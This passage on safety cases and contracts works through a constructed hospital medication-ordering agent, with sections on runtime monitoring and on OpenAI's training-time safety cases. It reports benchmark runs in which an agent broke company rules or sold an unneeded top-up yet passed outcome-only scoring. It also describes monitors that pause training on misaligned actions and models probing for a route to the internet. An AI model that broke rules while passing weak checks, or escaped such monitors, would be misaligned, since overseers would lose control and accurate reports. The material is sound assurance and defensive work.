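To support the claim "the gate held an order on a 20-minute-old list", the log needs to record the action and both times and be protected against editing, but it doesn't need the doctor's name. To claim that R01 version 1.0 let no old-list order through in March, the hospital would also need to record the rule's version and match every order in the ordering system to an entry in the gate's log. The gate's log cannot support a claim about how often H1 occurred, because it does not show whether a doctor changed the list after the agent fetched it. To find that out,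 reviewers would need to compare each committed order with the record system's history of changes.

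## How does a safety case rely on a contract?

In the constructed medication-order example, reviewers could accept R01 as a limit on the age of medication lists, but could not accept C1 as the main control for H1. The hospital's safety case has to make that difference clear to whoever decides whether the agent may commit orders. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case concerns a system in a given context. C1 can therefore supply only part of the argument. The rest has to explain why complying with the contract keeps patients safe in this hospital, with its staff and record system.

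### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the gate holds every order based on an old list". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as the results of the 299 test orders. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this case, the argument might be that the test orders were as varied as real ones and that the live gate runs the software the engineers tested.

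People tend to skip the argument connecting test results to claims, because claims are easy to write and results are easy to collect. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument "create the appearance of assurance". If the hospital files its 299 results under the claim "patients are safe from drug interactions", a busy reader may not notice that the tests checked only the age of the list.

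Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram to show which evidence supports which claim. Many use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which safety engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Five of its symbols are enough to draw the argument for H1.

| Element | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim breaks down into smaller claims |
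| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the argument takes as true without support |
| Undeveloped goal | Diamond under a rectangle | A claim that still needs support |

Correct timestamps and a gate that no order can bypass are assumptions in C1, but the hospital can't take either for granted. In the diagram, both should be rectangles with evidence beneath them, because readers would take an oval to mean that they need not look for evidence.

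### The argument for H1

Suppose the hospital wants to show that H1 happens at most once a month. Its engineers might draw this argument, which is constructed, like the rest of the example:

- G0: The hospital commits an order on an out-of-date medication list at most once a month.
  - Strategy: argue that C1 controls H1.
    - G1: Keeping R01 is sufficient to achieve G0.
    - G2: The gate enforces R01 on every order it receives.
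    - G3: The gate and the clinicians act in time.
    - G4: The fallback is safe.
    - G5: C1's assumptions hold.
      - A1: The list's timestamp is correct.
      - A2: No order can reach the ordering system except through the gate.

The engineers then attach evidence and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. "Software can have bugs" is too general to count, because it applies to every claim about software and gives the engineers nothing specific to test.

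| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | An estimate that H1 would occur about 15 times a day with the gate, down from about 17.5 | A doctor can change the list after the agent fetches it, as with the warfarin | Upheld, so G1 is false |
| G2 | 299 varied test orders on old lists, none committed | The gate may miscalculate a list's age when the clocks go back | Open until someone inspects the code or tests that night |
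| G3 | Approvals expire after five seconds; staff answered alerts in time in a daytime drill | Night staff may take longer | Open until the hospital runs a night drill |
| G4 | The ward's screen shows which orders the gate has held | A hold can interrupt a switch between two antibiotics | Upheld until the gate checks the whole switch |
| G5 | Changes to a test patient's record reached the gate within 20 seconds; log comparisons on 28 of 30 nights found no bypass | The agent may be able to create an order through the pharmacy's messaging tool | Open until someone tries it |

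The defeater about clocks challenges the evidence for G2, and a further test might answer it. The defeater about the warfarin shows that G1 is false, so more tests of the gate would not help, and the hospital needs a different control or claim.

G0 depends on all five claims, so losing G1 alone would leave it unsupported. The hospital's own estimate of fifteen a day, or about 450 a month, even contradicts G0.

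One way to repair the argument is to claim less. The hospital could replace G0 with a claim that the agent's orders rarely rest on a list more than 15 minutes old. C1 can support that, but the claim tells the hospital little about its patients' risk. The other way is to keep G0 and argue over the causes of H1, giving each cause its own branch:

- The agent skips the refresh. C1 addresses this, with G2 to G5 beneath it.
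- A doctor changes the list after the agent fetches it. The hospital could compare version numbers, but has not built this.
- Another clinic never reported a prescription. Staff could ask the patient, but nobody has measured how often this works.
- Nobody has entered the patient's medicines yet. The hospital could hold orders checked against an empty list, but has not written the rule.
- A doctor commits an order directly, using an old list. No control covers this.

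Four of the five branches end in a diamond. The new strategy also needs a claim that these are all the important causes, and that claim depends on the hazard analysis. The diagram makes C1 look less impressive, but the hospital can use it to see where to work next.

Even after the engineers have answered every defeater they can think of, some doubt remains about each claim, so an argument that depends on several claims can be much weaker than any one of them. Reviewers who are 95% confident in each of five claims should be only about 75% to 77% confident in all five, unless their doubts overlap.

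### Generating part of the argument

Sljivo and colleagues point out that a safety contract and a safety argument deal with the same information, which the contract captures more rigorously. They write a contract as C: ⟨A, G⟩; E, where A is the assumptions, G the guarantee and E the evidence. A program could turn these into a fragment of a safety argument. The guarantee becomes a goal, the evidence becomes a solution, and each assumption becomes a smaller goal. If another component's contract guarantees that assumption, the program attaches that contract's fragment underneath. If no contract does, the program adds a diamond to mark the smaller goal as undeveloped.

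The aircraft brakes show how the fragments connect. The braking system guarantees a command within 10 milliseconds, partly on the assumption that the control unit takes no more than 4 milliseconds. The control unit's contract guarantees this limit, assuming that each of its two redundant subsystems takes less than 3 milliseconds, that the switch between them takes less than 1 millisecond, and that the scheduler adds no delay. A program could follow these links down to the timing analyses.

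A claim can still be true when a link below it breaks. Suppose a new processor takes 3.5 milliseconds instead of 3. The control unit can no longer guarantee 4 milliseconds, so the program would mark that branch as unsupported. But the limits in the top contract add up to 9.1 milliseconds, and the extra half millisecond brings the total to 9.6, still within the 10 allowed, so the engineers may only need to revise the contracts.

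For the hospital, the same program could produce G2 and G5 with their evidence. It couldn't produce G1, because C1 doesn't include a reason why a 15-minute-old list is recent enough. Sljivo and colleagues note that arguing a contract is satisfied requires a written rationale as well as evidence. They also think engineers can judge a contract's completeness only against a reference such as a failure analysis. If the analysis omits a cause, the contract will probably omit it too, and so will the fragment.

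A checker could therefore verify C1 correctly while G0 has no support. It might also count C1 as satisfied when the timestamps are wrong, because the contract doesn't apply when an assumption fails. These problems are easier to overlook when the fragment is generated automatically, because it can look complete, with evidence under every goal it contains. Someone still has to write the claim that connects the fragment to the hazard and then try to defeat it.

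### Contracts in frameworks for AI

Existing frameworks for AI safety cases can accommodate a contract, though in different places. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, covers a single learned component and starts from the safety requirements that the wider system places on it. Engineers then build arguments about the training data, the learning process, the tests of the finished model and its deployment in the system.

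The gate has no learned component, so AMLAS adds little to the argument for R01. AMLAS would be useful if the hospital trained a classifier to decide which held orders are urgent. The contract on delays might then require the classifier to miss no more than one urgent order in 1,000, and AMLAS would require evidence about the training examples as well as the test results. AMLAS fits the agent's language model less well, because a hospital that buys a model from a vendor usually can't inspect the training data.

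The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which York researchers published in 2025, covers the whole system. Developers consider safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, combine social and technical evidence in one argument, and build on established safety practice. C1 would supply some of the technical evidence, but the hospital would also have to ask whom the gate affects. For example, if records from a neighbouring hospital update slowly, the gate may hold orders for that hospital's patients more often and delay their treatment, even though the average delay looks acceptable.

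Lee and colleagues offer templates that developers can fill in and combine. They divide claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, which can overlap. R01 fits most naturally as a constraint, since it limits what the agent can do without describing the model's abilities. Lee and colleagues also describe earlier templates for autonomous systems, including one for hazard analysis and one for safety monitors. The hospital would need both, because the monitor template would have no place for G1's explanation of how patients come to harm.

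Some of their arguments are comparative, meaning that developers argue a new system is no worse than an existing one. The hospital could count how often doctors committed orders on out-of-date lists before the agent arrived. If it happened 20 times a day, 15 with the agent would be an improvement. But Lee and colleagues note that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines have never been formally certified, so the hospital would still have to argue that 15 a day is acceptable.

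### Evidence from whole runs

G2 is a claim about a component, whereas G0 is about a hospital in which doctors, software and an agent all act on the same record. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, bears on the gap between these claims. Conventional testing relies on the assumption that evidence about components, plus some integration tests, can support a claim about the system. With agents, failures often arise from the way planning, memory, tools and people interact. The interrupted switch between antibiotics is one such failure, since the gate and the agent each did what their designers intended.

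The survey found 105 papers mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. One person screened the papers. The counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. Mirto and colleagues recommend contracts that limit an agent's autonomy, together with tests of realistic scenarios.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) considers how to combine evidence about an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of messages and actions in a run. In one recorded run, a telephone company's agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway, and passed because the benchmark checked only the outcome. In another, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold a top-up that made sense only if the data had run out. An agent that fetches a new medication list and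 then ignores the warfarin on it would make the same kind of mistake.

Huang applied several methods to 456 runs from this benchmark, adding them one at a time.

| Methods in use | Runs flagged by at least one |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 231 |
| Plus a checker for the company's rules | 391 |
| Plus a check on whether the agent's reasons still stood | 401 |
| Plus a monitor trained to predict failure | 407 |

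The rule checker found 160 runs that the scoring had missed, which is a strong reason to examine how an agent reaches its result. The monitor agreed with the scoring on 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang attributes this agreement to shared labels, so a safety case that cited the monitor and the scoring as separate evidence would count one source twice.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not treat them as safe because each method can detect only certain kinds of failure. None can detect, for instance, whether someone chose true facts to mislead the agent. Huang includes these runs in what he calls the residual, along with every requirement that the evidence fails to establish or doesn't address.

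Huang proposes a ledger that gives each requirement one of three statuses. In the hospital's ledger, "the agent's own password cannot create an order" might be established. "Clinicians answer urgent alerts within five minutes" would be addressed but not established, because staff have done only a daytime drill. "The list has not changed since the agent fetched it" would be unaddressed. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, similarly holds that people should rely on agents nobody fully understands only if the unknowns are visible.

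Unlike the other methods, the gate can guarantee that a rule holds in every run. Huang's main example is a rule against restoring a phone line once the record shows that its contract has ended. The gate can guarantee this if every relevant call goes through it and the state it checks is the one in force when the call runs. The hospital has the same two conditions, in A2 and in the five-second limit on approvals. The guarantee covers only what the record shows. Showing that the phone contract has really ended also requires evidence that the record is current.

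Huang also proves when an exact check is possible. Let z be a situation, q(z) what the checker observes in it, and f(z) whether it is safe. A checker can be right in every situation only if

q(z) = q(z′) implies f(z) = f(z′).

Two situations that the checker can't distinguish must have the same answer. Suppose the agent fetched two patients' lists 12 minutes ago, and a doctor has since started one patient on warfarin, while the other patient's list hasn't changed. A gate that reads only the age of the lists must make the same decision for both, whatever its time limit, but a gate that compares version numbers can distinguish the two cases.

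### One claim among ten

Military planners face a similar problem with agents for command and control, which gather information and propose actions to commanders. In June 2026 the United States Department of War announced one such system, Agent Network, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how far these practices could support such promises. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current, and found that agents weaken all eight.

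They conclude that the documented record does not support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour. They instead propose ten narrower claims, which become realistic only as the test methods mature. Three concern what the system may do: it stays within a defined mission, its whole course of action is correct, and it obeys executable constraints. Another three concern stability over time, and the last four concern how several agents work together.

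An executable constraint has the same role as R01. Suppose a contract forbids an agent from recommending an action unless its latest sighting of a vehicle is less than an hour old. A program can enforce that, but the vehicle may have moved since the sighting. The constraint might hold in every run even when the recommendation is wrong, so the safety case would still need evidence for the claim that the agent's recommendations are correct.

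Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as a weak point but do not assess it, partly because that needs studies of people, which their review did not cover. This omission matters a great deal to C1 because G4 and half of G3 in the argument for H1 depend on clinicians. A contract whose fallback is "ask a person" therefore needs evidence beyond the ten claims. For gaps that nobody can yet close with evidence, Richard and colleagues recommend naming an owner and setting conditions under which the approval expires.

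### Safety cases before training continues

Companies that build frontier models have begun to discuss safety cases for training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard to make, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

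The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation, but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend a live monitor that looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run before harm occurs. They also recommend attacking every service the model could reach during training, to find gaps before the model does.

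The automatic pause resembles a behavioural contract, and the five claims for H1 also apply to it. A reviewer would ask whether stopping the listed kinds of action is enough to prevent harm, whether the monitor covers every action, whether the pause comes in time, whether pausing is safe, and whether the model can act by any other route. Pausing is much easier to defend here than in a hospital, because no patient depends on the training run continuing. The monitor is harder to defend because it has to recognise misaligned behaviour in forms its designers may not have seen, whereas C1's gate only compares two times.

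OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from the training systems. Their failures support the assumption that there is no way out, but only for models about as capable as the ones that tried. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that the September proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

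### Does a contract only move the burden?

The best argument for building a safety case around contracts is that reviewers don't have to trust the AI as much. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that nobody can currently understand a learned system well enough to show that it will almost never fail. They would surround it with simpler guards, similar to Rushby's safety kernel, so that the whole system could have strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the AI. Engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software whose quality they can't establish.

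The objection is that a contract moves the difficult questions into its wording and its assumptions about the surroundings instead of resolving them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. A guard can't detect an error without well-defined safety requirements. In many systems it also needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as when a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles.

For H1, the case for the contract is strong on G2, because reviewers can establish that the gate refuses old lists without knowing anything about the language model. G5 isn't easy to establish, but staff can investigate it, whereas nobody can settle whether a language model will ever ignore an old list. The contract helps by replacing that question with ones that staff can answer.

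The argument still depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose an update makes the agent stop refreshing its lists, so that all 1,000 orders a day arrive with an old list. If the gate catches 99% of them, it holds 990. At three minutes each, clinicians would need almost 50 hours a day to answer the alerts, and the other ten orders would still get through. The gate would perform as well as before, but G4 would no longer hold. The "weak assumptions" about the AI therefore have to include a limit on how often it needs stopping.

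The objection to G1 succeeds. Improving the gate cannot make a recent list current, so the argument now depends on a number that nobody can justify for this hazard.

Suppose that, under a better contract, the ordering system commits an order only if the list's version number is unchanged, and the agent has no other way to create an order. G1 would then follow almost directly for every change that reaches the record. Medicines that never reach the record would still need a separate control, however the hospital built the gate.

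## What happens to the safety case when a contract is broken or the system changes?

The safety case in the constructed medication-order example relies on figures and test results from a particular period: 20 old-list orders a day, a gate that misses at most 1% of them, and timestamps that were correct when engineers tested them. Once the agent is in use, events will confirm or contradict them. Four kinds of event call for different responses.

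| Event | Constructed example | Immediate response | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 blocks an unsafe order | The gate holds the 09:20 ibuprofen order | A clinician sees the warfarin on the new list and cancels the order | Add one to the count of demands |
| C1 misses an unsafe order | An order goes through on a 40-minute-old list | Staff stop the drug before the patient takes it | Find the cause and recalculate the miss rate |
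| C1 blocks a safe order | The list is old, but nobody has changed it | A clinician releases the order | Add one to the count of demands and record the delay |
| An assumption turns out false | The record system stamps old copies as new | The agent loses write access until engineers fix the fault | Reopen every claim that relies on the timestamps |

The hospital can't find misses in the gate's log, because a missed order looks like any other order the gate allowed. It needs a separate check that compares each committed order with the record system's history of when the agent fetched the list.

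A false assumption is the most serious of these events because it also casts doubt on past decisions. Suppose staff discover that the record system has been stamping old copies as new for three days. The agent has committed about 3,000 orders since the fault began, and nobody knows which used old lists. Staff would have to review them all, starting with the drugs that have the most dangerous interactions. The gate would have held fewer orders than usual during that time, so an unexplained drop in held orders also deserves investigation.

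### When successful blocks are bad news

A rise in held orders can undermine the safety case, even though it may look like proof that the gate is useful. Suppose that after a model update the agent submits 60 old-list orders a day instead of 20. The gate still misses 1% of them, so breaches of R01 rise from 73 a year to about 219. Clinicians also spend three hours a day on alerts instead of one.

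The safety case therefore needs an upper limit on demands as well as on misses. At 20 demands a day, the hospital expects about 140 a week. If they arrive independently, the weekly total would rarely exceed 175 by chance. Real demands probably cluster around ward rounds, so the hospital should set the limit from its own records. When the total exceeds the limit, staff need to find out why. The agent may have stopped refreshing its lists, the record system may have slowed down, or the agent may be resubmitting the same blocked order.

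The process industries, such as chemicals, already require this kind of check. Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* cites the industries' standard IEC 61511-1, which requires operators to monitor whether a protective system's reliability figures match those its designers assumed.

### From a broken contract to the affected claim

Jaradat and Punnekkat use contracts to compare a component's failure rate in service with the maximum rate that safety allows. Designers often take a component's expected failure rate from a handbook or a vendor, and the actual rate may turn out to be higher. The method starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause a hazard. Engineers use it to identify the most critical components and calculate the maximum failure rate each can have without making the hazard too likely.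 They write that maximum into a contract, with references to the relevant parts of the fault tree and the safety argument.

One example is a driverless factory vehicle that might fail to detect an obstacle. The assumed failure rate of its control system is 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour, and the contract allows up to 3.41 × 10⁻¹², about 8.5 times as much. If the observed rate reaches the maximum, the contract is broken. Engineers then follow the contract's references to the affected parts of the fault tree and the argument, and may add a redundant component or fit a more reliable one.

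The references are useful, but these figures are almost impossible to check in practice. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have to run continuously for about 33,000 years before a single failure would be within the limit, so in any real fleet the first failure would break the contract. Ten years without a failure would support only a rate below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ with 90% confidence, which is thousands of times the maximum. Monitoring can therefore disprove the assumed rate but not confirm it. A few weeks of data would be enough to check the hospital's assumption of 20 demands a day.

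The SUCCESS project applied contracts to autonomous machines in a quarry. In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat describe the project's chain of tools, which they tested on simulators of real Volvo construction machines. One contract guarantees safe loading and unloading. It assumes, among other things, that commands arrive within 50 milliseconds and that the vehicle responds to its onboard commands within 100 milliseconds. The tools compare these limits with simulation data. If the conditions hold, the result becomes evidence for the corresponding claim in OpenCert, a program for editing safety arguments.

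If a command arrives late, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. In response, the team evaluated control actions, such as giving the vehicle more time to slow down and stop, then updated the contract and the affected claims. The tools matched contract parameters by name and value but used text matching to change the wording of claims. Someone should read those changes, because a program can replace "50 milliseconds" with "80 milliseconds" without establishing that 80 is safe. Ul Muram and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which the documents take priority over the safety of the system.

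### Indicators attached to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. The idea comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses the definition from the standard's 2023 edition. The agent's average time to draft an order is an ordinary performance measure, because the hospital could miss its target for this without any safety claim becoming false.

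Leading indicators give early warning, while lagging indicators record failures and harm. For the claim that the hospital's fallback is safe, the weekly number of demands is a leading indicator, and the number of patients who bleed after an interaction is a lagging one. The hospital needs both, because bleeding is too rare to give a quick warning, and a normal number of demands doesn't show that patients are safe.

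A safety case that takes in such data during operation is called a dynamic safety case. Jaradat and Punnekkat trace the term to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, which describes four activities: identifying what is uncertain in the safety case, monitoring the system, analysing the data to update confidence in the claims, and responding. The response should depend partly on how urgently people need to know. For example, an order that bypassed the gate justifies a phone call at night, but a slow rise in demands could wait for a weekly meeting.

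### What two missed orders do to confidence

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to update confidence automatically. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. With a larger W, uncertainty shrinks more slowly as evidence accumulates.

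For the claim that the gate holds old-list orders, the 299 clean tests give r = 299 and s = 0. Suppose the hospital's separate check then finds two misses among the next ten demands.

| Evidence in the constructed example | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 clean tests | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 |
| The ten new demands alone | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both together, adding the counts | 0.987 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
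| Both together, with a penalty for the misses | 0.823 | 0.171 | 0.006 |

Adding the counts barely changes the belief. If the two misses had come among 600 demands, belief would have risen to 0.996, because the other 598 demands would have reduced the uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann want confidence to fall promptly after a violation and recover slowly, so they add a penalty that moves belief into disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest group of observations. Uncertainty stays unchanged. The operation comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The table's final figures are based on the assumption that it moves exactly one sixth of the belief, to match the disbelief of 0.167.

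The demonstration used a simulated car that looks for traffic cones. Each group contained ten camera frames, and a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones in it. Belief fell after violations and then slowly recovered. The simulator provided every cone's position, so misses were easy to count. The hospital's check instead depends on the record system's history, which could be wrong.

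The resulting belief of 0.82 is hard to interpret. It does not mean that the gate will hold 82% of old-list orders, and it depends on how the engineers group the observations. If the two misses had fallen in a group of 20 demands, the same calculation would have left belief at about 0.90. Herd and Heinemann assume that the groups are independent, which may not be true of consecutive orders from one ward round.

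An ordinary confidence limit is more useful for the hazard log. If the tests resemble real demands, two misses in 309 orders support a miss rate of at most about 2% with 95% confidence. The hospital would have to raise its figure for breaches of R01 from 73 a year to about 150. Even that may be too low. A gate that misses 1% of old lists would miss two or more out of ten only about 0.4% of the time, so something has probably changed since the tests.

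Suppose both misses happened on the night the clocks went back. Belief would recover over the following months without a miss, even if nobody had fixed the gate, and the fault would return next autumn. The hospital should therefore keep a miss open until someone has found and corrected its cause, whatever happens to the score.

### Confidence that depends on the situation

An overall average can also hide a fault that occurs only in certain conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as a foggy night or a clear day, and keeps a separate guarantee for each. When it is unclear which situation applied, the evidence is split between the possible situations according to their probability. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, the failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the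 count for dry weather.

They tested the method on a program that detects people in images of roads:

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so the overall figure is badly wrong for those conditions, even though it looks precise. The uncertainty from such a small sample is a reason to collect more images or to keep the car off the road in such fog.

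The hospital could separate day from night in the same way. If the gate missed none of 540 demands by day and three of 60 at night, the overall estimate would be 99.3%, but the estimate for nights would be only 93.5%. Dividing the data too finely, however, would leave too few demands in each situation. Ten wards, three types of order and two shifts would make 60 situations, so 600 demands a month would average only ten per situation.

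The hazard analysis can help engineers choose which situations to separate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives conditions such as fog and poor lighting from the hazards of an automated parking system. Live measurements of these conditions then update the system's confidence score. Engineers applying the same approach to the hospital might separate emergency admissions, whose medication lists change quickly, from patients waiting for routine surgery.

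CUBICS never gives old data less weight, so a year of good results could hide a fault that began yesterday. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot detect situations nobody has defined. For example, it would not help when a ward switches to paper records during a computer failure, unless somebody had defined that situation.

### Changes that should reopen the review

The hospital shouldn't wait for a missed order before it reviews the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) warns that evidence can fail to support a claim because it concerns a previous version of the system. The 299 results remain true of the gate that the engineers tested, but they may say little about its replacement. At least six kinds of change should prompt a review:

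| Change | What could go wrong in the constructed example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent refreshes its lists less often | The number of demands, in a trial without write access |
| Prompt | A shorter prompt omits the instruction to refresh | The number of demands, in the same kind of trial |
| Tool | A new messaging tool can create orders without the gate | Every route to the ordering system |
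| Data source | A new record system stamps lists with their delivery time | How quickly changes to a test record reach the gate |
| User group | The emergency department sends more urgent orders | The hazard analysis and the response to held orders |
| Threshold | A 30-minute limit allows lists that are out of date about 6% of the time instead of 3% | The estimate for H1 and the tests around the limit |

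A review does not have to repeat everything. If only the model changes, the tests of the gate remain useful as long as the new agent's orders resemble the test orders.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot patrols at full speed, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. Engineers model the robot in PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in the model, and write the properties to check in a separate file. When someone saves that file, new software reruns PRISM and rebuilds part of the safety argument. Each property becomes a claim, linked to its formula and to the latest result.

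The framework also includes plans for operation and later changes. Engineers label each claim with the assumption it needs, a minimum confidence score and the cost of replacing its evidence. A failed assumption or a score below the minimum reopens the claim. After a software update, a new feature or persistent alerts, engineers classify the claims as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which evidence to replace first. So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage, and people still add the labels by hand.

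Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on sale. Providers will have to write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not require a safety case, but a provider could also use the monitoring data in one.

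### Can automatic updates hide a flawed argument?

The main objection to these methods is that current data can make a safety case look sound even if its reasoning is wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that numerical methods can be subjective and hard to interpret, and proposes a method that uses phrases such as "very high belief".

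The nuclear robot example shows how an automated argument could include a formula that is weaker than the claim it supports. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes it enter its cautious mode. As printed, the formula requires only that the robot is at some point in cautious mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second would satisfy it. A separate check in the paper does require the correct speed after each radiation reading, but the automatic argument does not use its results. The software could recheck the formula after every change and record each result as support for a claim that the formula does not establish.

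The hospital's safety case could mislead people in a similar way. Every old-list order the gate holds could raise confidence in the gate. A manager who saw only an average score for the whole case might then think the argument was getting stronger, even though R01 still doesn't control H1.

This is a good reason to limit what the software may do by itself. The hospital could let it reopen a claim, but let only a person close one and require them to record why. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording such reasons, especially when someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check them. If several claims reopen together, staff should start with the doubts that matter most, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends for problems that emerge after deployment. For example, they would address a doubt about whether R01 controls H1 before one about a slow alert on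 a quiet ward.

The hospital should also attach an indicator to H1 itself. Each night, a program could count the orders committed that day on a list that had changed since the agent fetched it. The safety case allows one such order a month, and the hospital expects about 15 a day, so the indicator would probably cross its threshold on the first day.
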